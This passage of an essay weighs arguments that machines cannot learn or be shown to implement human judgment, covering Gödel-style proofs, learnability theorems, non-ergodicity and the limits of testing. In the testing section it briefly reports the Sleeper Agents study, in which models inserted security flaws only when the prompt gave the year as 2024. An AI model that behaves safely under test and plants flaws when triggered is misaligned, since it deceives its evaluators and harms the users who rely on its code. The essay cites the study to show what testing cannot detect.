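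This condition is much weaker than understanding. In the five-word dictionary described earlier, a reader who knows only "hot" cannot work out "fire" and "light", because each is defined using the other. But both are groundable by Liu's definition, since the entry for "fire" contains "hot".

A "judgment system", for Liu, is a fixed set of algorithmic rules that decide when to connect a symbol to something grounded. The paper argues that a language together with its judgment system forms a larger fixed system, and that every such system, if consistent, proves some sentence it cannot ground. Liu constructs this sentence by Gödel's method:

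P is true if and only if P is not groundable.

The proof considers two cases. If P is not groundable, then P is true and the system proves it, as the theorem requires. If P is groundable, the system proves that P is false, and Liu concludes that the system would then be inconsistent. This does not follow, because the system would be inconsistent only if it also proved P, and a groundable sentence need not be true or provable. "Fire is cold", for example, uses only groundable words and is false. P could be false without contradiction, like the self-referential sentence "This sentence has four words", which has five.

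Liu could add the premise that all groundable sentences are true, but then the theorem would no longer be about the connection between symbols and experience. Treating a fixed judgment system as a closed one is also a problem. A thermostat's rules never change, but what it does depends on the temperature of the room. Likewise, a robot with a camera could use fixed rules to connect new words to things it had never seen.

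Even if the proof worked, the theorem might apply to human judges too. If their brains follow computable laws, then by Liu's reasoning each judge is also a fixed system, and people manage to judge despite the theorem's limit. If their brains don't follow such laws, the theorem doesn't apply to them, but an argument against machine judgment needs to establish that brains don't follow computable laws. Contact with the world cannot exempt only human judges, because machines can have sensors.

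### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a more solid result. They consider AI systems that can answer a problem or say "don't know", and define three properties:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. Saying "don't know" does not count against it.
- A group of people trust a system if they all assume that it is accurate.
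- A system has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. The proof is short for a system A that always finishes and uses no randomness. Consider a program Q with these instructions:

Run A on the question "Does Q stop?" If A answers "yes", loop forever. Otherwise, stop.

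If A answers "yes", Q never stops and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore never answers "yes", so Q stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that Q stops, but A cannot give that answer. Its developers could build a new version that handles Q, but the new version would have its own equivalent of Q.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that use randomness or might run forever, and to planning problems. They also show that even if a system only has to give probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99 but about which the system must answer "don't know".

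These results do not show that people can reason in ways no machine can, and the paper distinguishes its aim from that of Lucas and Penrose. The people in the proof have an advantage only because Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of trust lets them assume that A is accurate. As in Putnam's reply to Lucas, a machine could also work out that Q stops *if* A is accurate. If the people's trust is misplaced, their conclusion about Q may be false.

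A human judge is in the same position as A. Imagine a judge, Maria, who is right whenever she gives an answer, and whose clerks trust her completely. A device shows her the question "Will this lamp be on in one minute?" If she answers "yes", the device keeps the lamp off, and if she says anything else, it turns the lamp on. Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, so Maria has to say she doesn't know. The lamp comes on, as her clerks could have predicted. By the paper's standard, Maria does not have human-level reasoning.

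Real judges avoid Maria's predicament only because they sometimes make mistakes. A complete implementation of human judgment would have to make such mistakes too. It would not be accurate in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense, so their theorem does not rule it out.

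## Could such a machine be learned from human data?

Even if a machine with the right responses could exist, engineers would still have to find it, and their main method is to train a network on records of what people say and do. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts well-known arguments against language models by what they imply about computation. Many amount to the claim that a model cannot learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data, even when critics seemed to be saying something stronger. Two groups of critics have tried to support such claims with mathematics.

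### An engineer with perfect data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so they grant that a suitable program exists. They then ask whether a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, could find that program by learning from examples.

Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and a situation has n digits. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, which contains no errors or irrelevant details. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

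Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s, so |B_s| / |B| is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour would look human. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

This is a very low bar. Suppose there are four possible behaviours, of which one is human-like, and the margin is 1/n². If situations have 100 digits, a program passes if it is right 25.01% of the time. Ingenia's method only has to produce such a program with some probability, which may also be small.

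Van Rooij and colleagues claim that the problem is nevertheless intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, which a computer can do easily, while a method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

### From one hard problem to another

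The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples, each made up of n binary digits and a label, 0 or 1. She must decide whether some short, fast program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and she is promised that one of the two is true. With 100 digits, "noticeably better" might mean right more than about 50.1% of the time.

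The two cases can be hard to tell apart, even though they are very different. Suppose the labels come from a cipher with a secret key. A short program that contains the key gets every label right, but the labels look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. Trying every program is hopeless, since there are 2^1,000 strings of just 1,000 binary digits.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, but this is unproved.

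Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method that solves her learning problem.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the digits as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, a perfect program must exist, because the promise rules out anything in between. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program.
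5. So Ingenia's method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if the usual assumptions hold.

They call the result the Ingenia theorem and conclude from it that any system built in the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of a mind, such as language or reasoning. They argue that building the capacities separately would not help, because fitting them together would then be intractable. They regard today's systems as "decoys" that look human only until someone tests them rigorously.

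### Which distributions does the theorem cover?

The weak point in van Rooij and colleagues' argument is the distribution D. When they describe Ingenia's problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 2 they give her method examples that have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on a cipher, in which case it couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

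Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof works only if Ingenia's method has to succeed on every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. In that case, the theorem shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have accepted for decades. It doesn't show that human behaviour is among the things no fast method can learn.

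For example, solving Sudoku is NP-hard when the grid can be any size, but that does not make a newspaper puzzle hard. Showing that a particular kind of puzzle is hard requires facts about that kind.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. Every step of the proof still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. Yet networks have successfully learned to label those photographs since 2012. The proof would even apply to sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is trivial to learn.

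Human behaviour is also highly structured. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and the scenes people respond to consist of objects with edges and surfaces. These regularities exclude most of the distributions that the proof allows.

Van Rooij and colleagues set a low bar, which makes their conclusion easier to check. Writing is a kind of human behaviour, and the preceding text is the situation in which a writer chooses the next word. If a model has 50,000 tokens to choose from and a person might plausibly have used any of 50, a random choice would look human 0.1% of the time. Language models do far better than that on text they have never seen, even after many pages of context. Centaur also predicted the choices of new participants much better than chance.

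Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may succeed in trivially simple situations, and they could say that success on problems of one size doesn't show how the difficulty grows. But several pages of argument are not trivially simple, and the researchers apply their conclusion to language as well as to the whole mind. Beating chance is far from a complete implementation, so the models' success shows only that the theorem does not describe the difficulty of learning from human text.

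### Could someone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would have to be about human behaviour in particular. As Guerzhoy points out, that requires an exact mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. The missing definitions that Seo counts against attempts to build such a machine therefore also make it harder to prove that those attempts must fail.

One possible repair is to note that people can follow almost any procedure, including an encryption method, so some human behaviour would be as hard to learn as a cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that this helps. People follow long procedures with pen and paper, and if the data include their intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. Without those steps, the task may be unlearnable merely because the learner lacks a secret key. If Ann encrypts a message with a random key that only she has seen, no learner can predict what she will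 write. Her husband can't predict it either, and this doesn't show a gap in his judgment. A machine could match what Ann does by encrypting messages with its own random key.

A proof would also have to account for every learner's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some patterns over others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet apply the same small detectors across the whole picture, so they don't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website, reports a talk in which van Rooij and colleagues presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That wording leaves open whether a learner with suitable assumptions could do better.

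Children show that suitable biases exist. A child learns to talk and behave like the people around her from a few years of experience, although no fast method could do this for every possible distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that she starts with a human brain, and so has most of what Ingenia is looking for. That seems right, but the theorem doesn't settle whether engineers can find biases that work as well as hers.

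The theorem's defenders have not supplied the missing step. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and a post by van Rooij on X imply that the proof's restriction to distributions a computer can sample efficiently is important. But that restriction still allows ciphers and strings of nonsense that no person would utter, because a computer can produce them efficiently. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest repeat that the theorem rules out human-level AI through machine learning, and add that the sun will die out before it is achieved. They do not address the objection there, and nobody seems to have published a repaired proof.

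Guerzhoy's later paper also argues that if no physical process could feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, then either a widely held assumption about computation is false or humanity is an exponentially unlikely accident. This challenges the view that human-level language is intractable for every physical process, but it matters less for the Ingenia theorem. Ingenia has to reproduce the behaviour of one particular species, whereas natural selection had billions of years and could have produced some other intelligent creature.

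Guerzhoy's objection leaves the question of whether a machine can learn human behaviour as open as it was before the proof. He does not claim to have shown that one can.

### A gamble that grows on average

Landgrebe and Smith argue from the claim that people and their environments are non-ergodic, rather than from the difficulty of learning in general.

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Throwing a die is an example. If one person throws it a million times, her average will be close to 3.5, and so will the average of a million people who throw it once each. In symbols, for a quantity X,

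(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n → E[X] as n grows

where the left side follows a single case over time and E[X] is the average over all possible cases.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A player bets everything she has on the toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies her money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average over both results is

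(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so a large group of players gains 5% a round on average. But a player who keeps going will get about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her typical growth per round is therefore

√0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5%.

Suppose she starts with £100. After two rounds she has £225, £90, £90 or £36, with equal probability. The average is £110.25, but she has lost money in three of the four cases. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,150, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 pence. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge her likely result.

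### From the gamble to machine learning

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to AI through the statistics of learning. Training lowers a model's average error on its examples, but a low average error predicts good results on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution. For example, a model that has learned to recognise birds from summer photographs may do badly on photographs taken in snow. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so new cases never come from the same distribution as the old ones. They conclude that nobody can ever obtain an adequate sample of what human intelligence produces.

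The gamble doesn't support this step. It is non-ergodic, but its rule never changes. Anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can work out that the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.6 and equally likely, and can then calculate the average, the typical result and the odds of ending up ahead. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, because it is too regular.

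A simpler case shows that a process can be non-ergodic without changing. A drawer contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone takes a coin at random and tosses it forever. The coin's chance of heads stays the same, but her share of heads will approach either 90% or 10%, not the 50% average over both coins, so the process is non-ergodic.

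A model trained only on tosses of the first coin would predict the second one badly, which is the kind of failure Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. A model trained on many players would learn something more useful, namely to look at the first few tosses. After three heads in a row, the probability that the player has the first coin is

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) ≈ 99.9%

Language models adapt in a similar way when they use earlier parts of a conversation to predict later ones. This works only if the training data contain enough variety, and it would not help with a third coin that behaves like neither of the others. Some changes in the world are like that third coin. For those changes, the statistics show only that good results in training do not guarantee good results later, not that later results will be bad.

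Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a related criticism of Landgrebe and Smith's earlier book. He accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is a complex system of the kind they describe, but thinks it "goes too far" to infer, as they do, that no mathematical model of it can be good enough. In his view, they have shown at most that the kinds of model now available cannot model the brain perfectly. To show that it is impossible, they would have to rule out kinds of model that nobody has thought of yet.

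Rapaport also doubts that perfection is necessary. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable either. Rapaport would compare the number of serious accidents. This reply works well if a machine only has to be as competent as people, but less well if it has to implement judgment completely, leaving nothing out. Even a complete implementation, though, would only have to match what people do, not what a perfect predictor would do.

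### People learn in the same world

If a changing world made learning from past experience useless, people could not learn either. A doctor trained in 2010 had never seen Covid-19 before she had to treat it in 2020. She used what she knew about other infections and corrected herself as results came in.

Landgrebe and Smith agree that people can do this, and it is what they mean by intelligence. But then the brain is a finite physical system that copes with a non-ergodic world, so non-ergodicity alone cannot explain why a machine would fail. They need a further reason why engineers could not obtain a system that copes as the brain does, and theirs is that nobody can write down the brain's equations or sample its behaviour adequately. Training doesn't need the brain's equations, and the claim about sampling is the conclusion that the statistical argument failed to establish.

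A more modest version of their argument is harder to dismiss. People's judgments change as they live through new things, so their past judgments don't fully determine their future ones. Someone who learned the word "friend" before social media may now use it differently. The weights of most language models stay fixed between rounds of training. A model can be given text about recent events, but it doesn't accumulate decades of experience as a person does. A complete implementation would have to change as people do, so training once on a fixed dataset, however large, may not be enough. This is a reason to build machines that keep learning, and it doesn't show that such machines would fail.

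### Unfamiliar tasks in 2026

Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction that models will fail if evaluators keep testing them on new material that developers have kept out of training. They think models cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". This is already false if taken literally, because most long sentences that people type to a chatbot have never appeared anywhere before, and models usually respond to them sensibly. The prediction is more interesting if it is about new kinds of task.

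They are right that many test scores are poor evidence about this. They cite work in which commercial models guessed answer options that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the models had seen the questions in training. They also cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

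Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which includes non-public code, when it was released, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems are longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of the drop. They also concede that flawed tests do not show that an ability is missing.

ARC-AGI-3 is a better check on their prediction. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, keeps the games it uses for verified scores private. People can solve all of them. When the Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%, as Landgrebe and Smith would have expected. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

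In September the Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each used a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% on the Foundation's standard harness, which does not depend on the model's developer, and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Both scores date from the same day, so the difference is not progress over time.

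The lower score is the better one for comparing models. The higher one is also relevant here, because a machine that implements judgment could include any software its builders like. A score on one set of games cannot establish whether the software features behind the higher score would help as much on other unfamiliar tasks.

Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the prediction that models will fail on tasks kept out of their training. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that each game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike a marriage or a war, and that developers can practise on the public games. The test does have these limits, but this answer also makes the prediction harder to test, since any task with a clear score needs some fixed standard of success.

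Models did less well on other new tasks. On the 50 new grid puzzles that Beger and colleagues wrote, models rarely managed to use a rule in all five ways they were asked to. Solving an unfamiliar problem once is easier than using its solution in every way a person could.

### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman give another reason to think the world is too open for machines. They argue from affordances, a psychologist's term for the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer a creature with particular goals. A fallen log is a seat for a tired walker, a bridge for someone crossing a stream, and a barrier for a cyclist.

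Their argument is roughly this:

1. An object has an indefinite number of possible uses. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, hold a door open or, tied to a stick, spear a fish.
2. These uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce the next one from those already known.
3. So no algorithm can list all the uses of an object in advance.
4. A machine that runs on algorithms can find only the uses that follow from the descriptions and goals it already has.
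5. Living things regularly find and exploit new uses, so such a machine cannot have general intelligence.

In one of their examples, a robot has to open coconuts and its only tool is an engine block. The block's sharp corners would open them, but the robot cannot deduce this if its description of engine blocks does not mention sharp corners.

The conclusion that nobody can list every use is plausible. Kauffman has long argued something similar about evolution, where feathers that may first have kept animals warm later helped them to fly. The problem is the fourth step, which describes a robot that reasons only from a fixed list of properties, much like the programs Dreyfus criticised for lacking a rule about goldenrod. A robot with a camera receives an image of the corners whether or not anyone has described them. It can also experiment. If it drops a coconut on the block and the shell cracks,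 it can do the same again. To learn this way, it needs to be able to recognise an open coconut, but it doesn't need a list of everything an engine block can do.

Someone who cannot list every member of a set may still be able to find new ones. Nobody can write down every English sentence, but people produce new ones every day.

In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated players at hide-and-seek, and the players learned to use a box in a way the researchers had not known their simulation allowed. The players could move boxes and ramps, and received rewards only for hiding or finding each other. Hiders learned to build shelters, and seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. When hiders began to lock the ramps in place, seekers learned to get on top of a box and ride it to the shelter.

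If cracking a coconut on an engine block counts as a discovery when a person does it, then riding the box should count as one too. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that the simulation's rules had allowed box riding from the start, so the seekers discovered nothing truly new. But the laws of physics had always allowed the person's discovery too.

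## Could anyone tell that an implementation was complete?

Even if training did produce a complete implementation of human judgment, Seo thinks its makers could not tell that it was complete. He argues that nobody can define a concept exhaustively, so there is "no definitive criterion" for whether a machine has implemented it.

A criterion could be a standard for what counts as complete, or a test that someone could carry out. The input-output reading provides a standard, which is that the machine must match people's responses in every situation, whether or not anyone can define gold. But nobody has a test that could establish such a match, so Seo's claim is true of tests. Missing definitions are only part of the reason, since testing can't establish that a machine adds correctly in every case, even though mathematicians can define addition completely.

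### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit an operation he called "quus". If both numbers are below 57, x quus y is x + y, and otherwise it is 5, so 68 quus 57 is 5. If she answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57, that rules out quus, but not a version that departs from addition only above 1,000, or above a million.

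Any finite set of answers leaves endlessly many such alternatives. A machine that answers 2, 4 and 6 when given 1, 2 and 3 may be doubling each number. It may also be computing

f(x) = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number c. The added part is 0 for the three numbers tested, but the answer for 4 is 8 + 6c. After a fourth test, a formula with a fourth bracket would fit just as well.

Kripke was asking the harder question of what could make it true that she had meant "plus" all along. A tester only wants to know what the machine will do next, and can reasonably prefer simple explanations to contrived ones, although contrived ones are sometimes true. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only then, so the official results could not show whether a car was also clean on the road. Some of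 the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in ordinary driving.

### A box with two buttons

A tester who cannot open a machine may be unable to work out its inner state. The mathematician Edward Moore studied this problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), in which an experimenter can press a machine's buttons and watch its output but never look inside. A box with two buttons, a lamp and three possible inner states is simpler than Moore's own example and shows the difficulty.

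| Inner state | Button A | Button B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lamp flashes | Lamp stays dark |
| 2 | Lamp stays dark | Lamp stays dark |
| 3 | Lamp stays dark | Lamp flashes |

The box moves to state 1 after the tester presses any button. If she presses A and the lamp stays dark, the box was in state 2 or state 3. She could have distinguished these by pressing B first, but the box is now in state 1. If she starts with B and the lamp stays dark, she cannot tell whether the box was in state 1 or state 2. She can tell any two of the states apart by pressing the right button, but no sequence of presses is certain to identify the state the box started in.

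People are hard to test because a question about one case can change how someone thinks about the next. Software is easier to test because a tester can, for example, copy a language model or restart it from the same text, and ask about each case without the other question affecting the answer.

Another of Moore's results holds even if the tester has copies of the machine. For any finite set of experiments on a machine, some other machine would give the same outputs but behave differently later. If the tester knows the maximum number of inner states, she can in principle run enough experiments to determine how the machine behaves, but she may need an enormous number. For example, a two-button lock that opens only after the right sequence of 20 presses needs only about 20 inner states, but there are more than a million (2^20) sequences to try.

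In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and a tester who never gave the year as 2024 would have had no reason to suspect it.

### One checker for every program

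A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested, but in 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed that no single method can supply such proofs for every program. His theorem concerns what programs compute rather than how they are written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, such as giving the right answer to every sum, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

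Suppose a program J judged exactly as people do, and an inventor claimed to have a checker that could tell whether any given program always responds as J does. The inventor could take any program P and write a new program Q with these instructions:

Run P. If P stops, respond to the case as J would.

Suppose a program J implements human judgment, and a checker can tell whether any other program always responds as J does. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P first and then responds as J does. Q always responds as J does if P stops, but never responds if P runs forever, so we could use the checker to find out whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

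Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is correct. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that the 8,700 lines of C code at the core of an operating system called seL4 meet their specification. The theorem also matters less for language models, which always stop because they perform a limited amount of computation for each token and developers limit how many tokens they can read and write. A tester could therefore in principle try every possible input, though, as with the entries in Block's table, there are far too many to try in practice.

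The seL4 proof compared the code with a written specification. Nobody can write a specification for judgment, and Seo's point about definitions does matter here. Without a specification, the makers of a judging machine have nothing to prove their code against, so they have to rely on tests.

### What 3,000 cases can establish

Tests can't show that a machine never fails, but they can limit how often it is likely to fail. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 cases at random and the machine handles all of them as people would. If it failed on a fraction p of such cases, the probability of this result would be

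(1 − p)^3000

If a machine fails on 0.1% of cases, it has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random cases without a failure. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 random cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n random cases without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million cases.

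A machine that fails 0.1% of the time still gets 1,000 judgments wrong in every million. The limit also applies only to the kind of case the tester drew. Suppose she takes her cases from a hospital's records, and one patient in 100,000 has a snakebite. There is a 97% chance that her 3,000 cases include no snakebites, so the machine could misjudge every snakebite and still pass. A hospital may accept this risk because it mostly needs the machine for ordinary patients, but a claim of complete implementation covers every situation a person could meet, including the rare ones.

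The tester could look for rare cases on purpose. This finds more failures, but if she finds none, the 3/n limit no longer applies because the cases are no longer a random sample.

She also has to recognise a failure, which is easy for multiplication. But if competent doctors would disagree about a patient, she may not be able to tell from a single answer whether the machine has failed.

### Scoring a model against the best possible one

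In *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022), Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a score that allows for such disagreement:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − best possible error)

Suppose people decide which job applicants should get an interview, and on every application 70% of them give one answer and 30% the other. A model has to predict what a randomly chosen person will say. Tossing a coin is wrong half the time, so the naive error is 0.50. The best prediction is always the majority's answer, with an error of 0.30. If the model predicts the majority's answer for 95% of the applications and the minority's for the rest, its error is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.32. Its completeness is

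(0.50 − 0.32) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.18 / 0.20 = 90%

A model with an error of 32% is close to the best possible if no model could get below 30%. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a leading theory of how people value gambles was about 95% complete when measured against the lowest achievable error.

The score measures prediction, which is different from implementation. A machine that gives the majority's answer 70% of the time and the minority's 30%, just as people do, agrees with a randomly chosen person in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, so its error is 0.42 and its completeness only 40%. A machine that always gives the majority's answer scores 100%. Evaluators can avoid this problem by having each machine state a probability and applying the logarithmic penalty used to train language models. The best possible score then goes to a machine that states a 70% probability for the majority's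 answer.

The best possible error also depends on what the researchers recorded. Suppose they later learn what time each person read each application, and this lowers the best possible error to 0.20. The model's error is still 0.32, but its completeness falls to 0.18/0.30, or 60%. A model can therefore be 100% complete relative to the recorded facts and still miss something that matters to people. As Dreyfus argued with the example of the horse and the goldenrod, nobody can list everything that might matter.

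### How much do people disagree?

Professionals disagree more than most people expect. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, discusses a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average prison term was 7.0 years, and sentences for a given case had a standard deviation of about 3.4 years. The book also describes an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The two typically differed by 55% of their average price, so one might ask for $9,500 and the other for $16,700.

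To tell whether a machine sentences offenders as judges do, an evaluator has to compare the spread of its sentences with the spread of theirs, as well as the averages. A machine could easily pass a test that only requires it to differ from judges no more than they differ from one another, without reproducing any of their variety. If judges' sentences in the same case follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.4 years, then on average two randomly chosen judges will be 3.8 years apart, while a machine that always gives the mean sentence will be only 2.7 years from a randomly chosen judge.

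People also disagree with themselves. In a 2016 article, Kahneman and three colleagues reported that when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61. When software developers estimated on two different days how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

This limits how often a machine that is supposed to implement one person's judgment can be expected to agree with her. If she would find a defendant guilty on 60% of days, a "not guilty" from the machine doesn't count as a failure. A tester needs about 200 answers to the same case to distinguish a 60% tendency from a 50% one fairly reliably. A machine can supply these in minutes, but a person would soon remember what she had said before. The tester can therefore measure the machine's tendencies far more precisely than the person's.

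### Turing tests in 2026

In a Turing test, the interrogator only has to tell the machine from a person, so no one has to define a failure. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen used Turing's original arrangement, in which an interrogator types to a human and a machine at the same time and decides which is the human. Undergraduates and people from an online research panel played 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

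GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when prompted to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Llama 3.1 won 56% with the same persona. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% and Llama 3.1 won 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, so some interrogators were easy to mislead.

These results show that GPT-4.5 can pass for a person in a short chat, but 73% is too high for a perfect imitation. An interrogator who can't tell the two witnesses apart has to guess, so the machine should win about half its games. GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half, so its conversation must have differed from that of the human participants in some way that interrogators noticed and took as a sign of humanity.

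The persona's effect also makes it harder to say what the test measures. The model's weights were the same with and without the persona, and brief answers seem natural from a shy young person. Interrogators mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. They were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway.

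Jones and Bergen later ran 396 fifteen-minute games with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 also reached a win rate of at least 50%. The typical conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before, but it covered very little of what people make judgments about.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish experiment, tested whether a less widely spoken language and a less familiar culture would help judges identify a model. The researchers expected the judges to do better than chance. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and three judges were undecided. The model met the preregistered criterion for passing. But with only 33 definite verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about one third to two thirds, so the experiment does not establish that they could do no better than chance.

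### The same verdict for different reasons

A test that compares only verdicts may also miss differences in how people and machines reach them. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues asked six language models to classify 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from their homepages. They compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites by fixed criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about a third of these unreliable. All six models made this mistake more often for right-leaning sites than for others.

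The models did nearly as well with only a site's web address as they did with its homepage. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.78 with the address and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on word associations and on what they learned in training, and they call the resulting appearance of knowledge "epistemia".

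A journalist could also rate many well-known news sites from their addresses alone, because she already knows their reputations. That doesn't show she can't evaluate a homepage. To find out whether a model can, researchers could give it new sites with no reputation, or put a reliable site's name on an unreliable site's text. If the model judges by the name where people would judge by the text, their verdicts will differ, and an input-output test can detect the difference in process.

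*Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes how the researchers also compared people and a model on 31 Italian-language sites. Fifty people each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, browsed six sites, read up to two articles on each and decided whether the site was reliable. A group of programs that all used Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The model usually ranked openness about a site's ownership among its top three criteria, while people rarely chose it and paid more attention to manipulative language and professional writing. Of the sites that people considered reliable, the model called about 80% unreliable.

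The two groups therefore differed even in their verdicts. The model did better in one respect, because its verdicts showed some agreement with NewsGuard's, while the participants rated NewsGuard's reliable and unreliable sites as reliable about equally often. Professional fact-checkers also look into who owns a site. The experiment shows that Gemini does not judge news sites as fifty Italian volunteers do, but it provides little evidence about whether Gemini judges them as an expert does.

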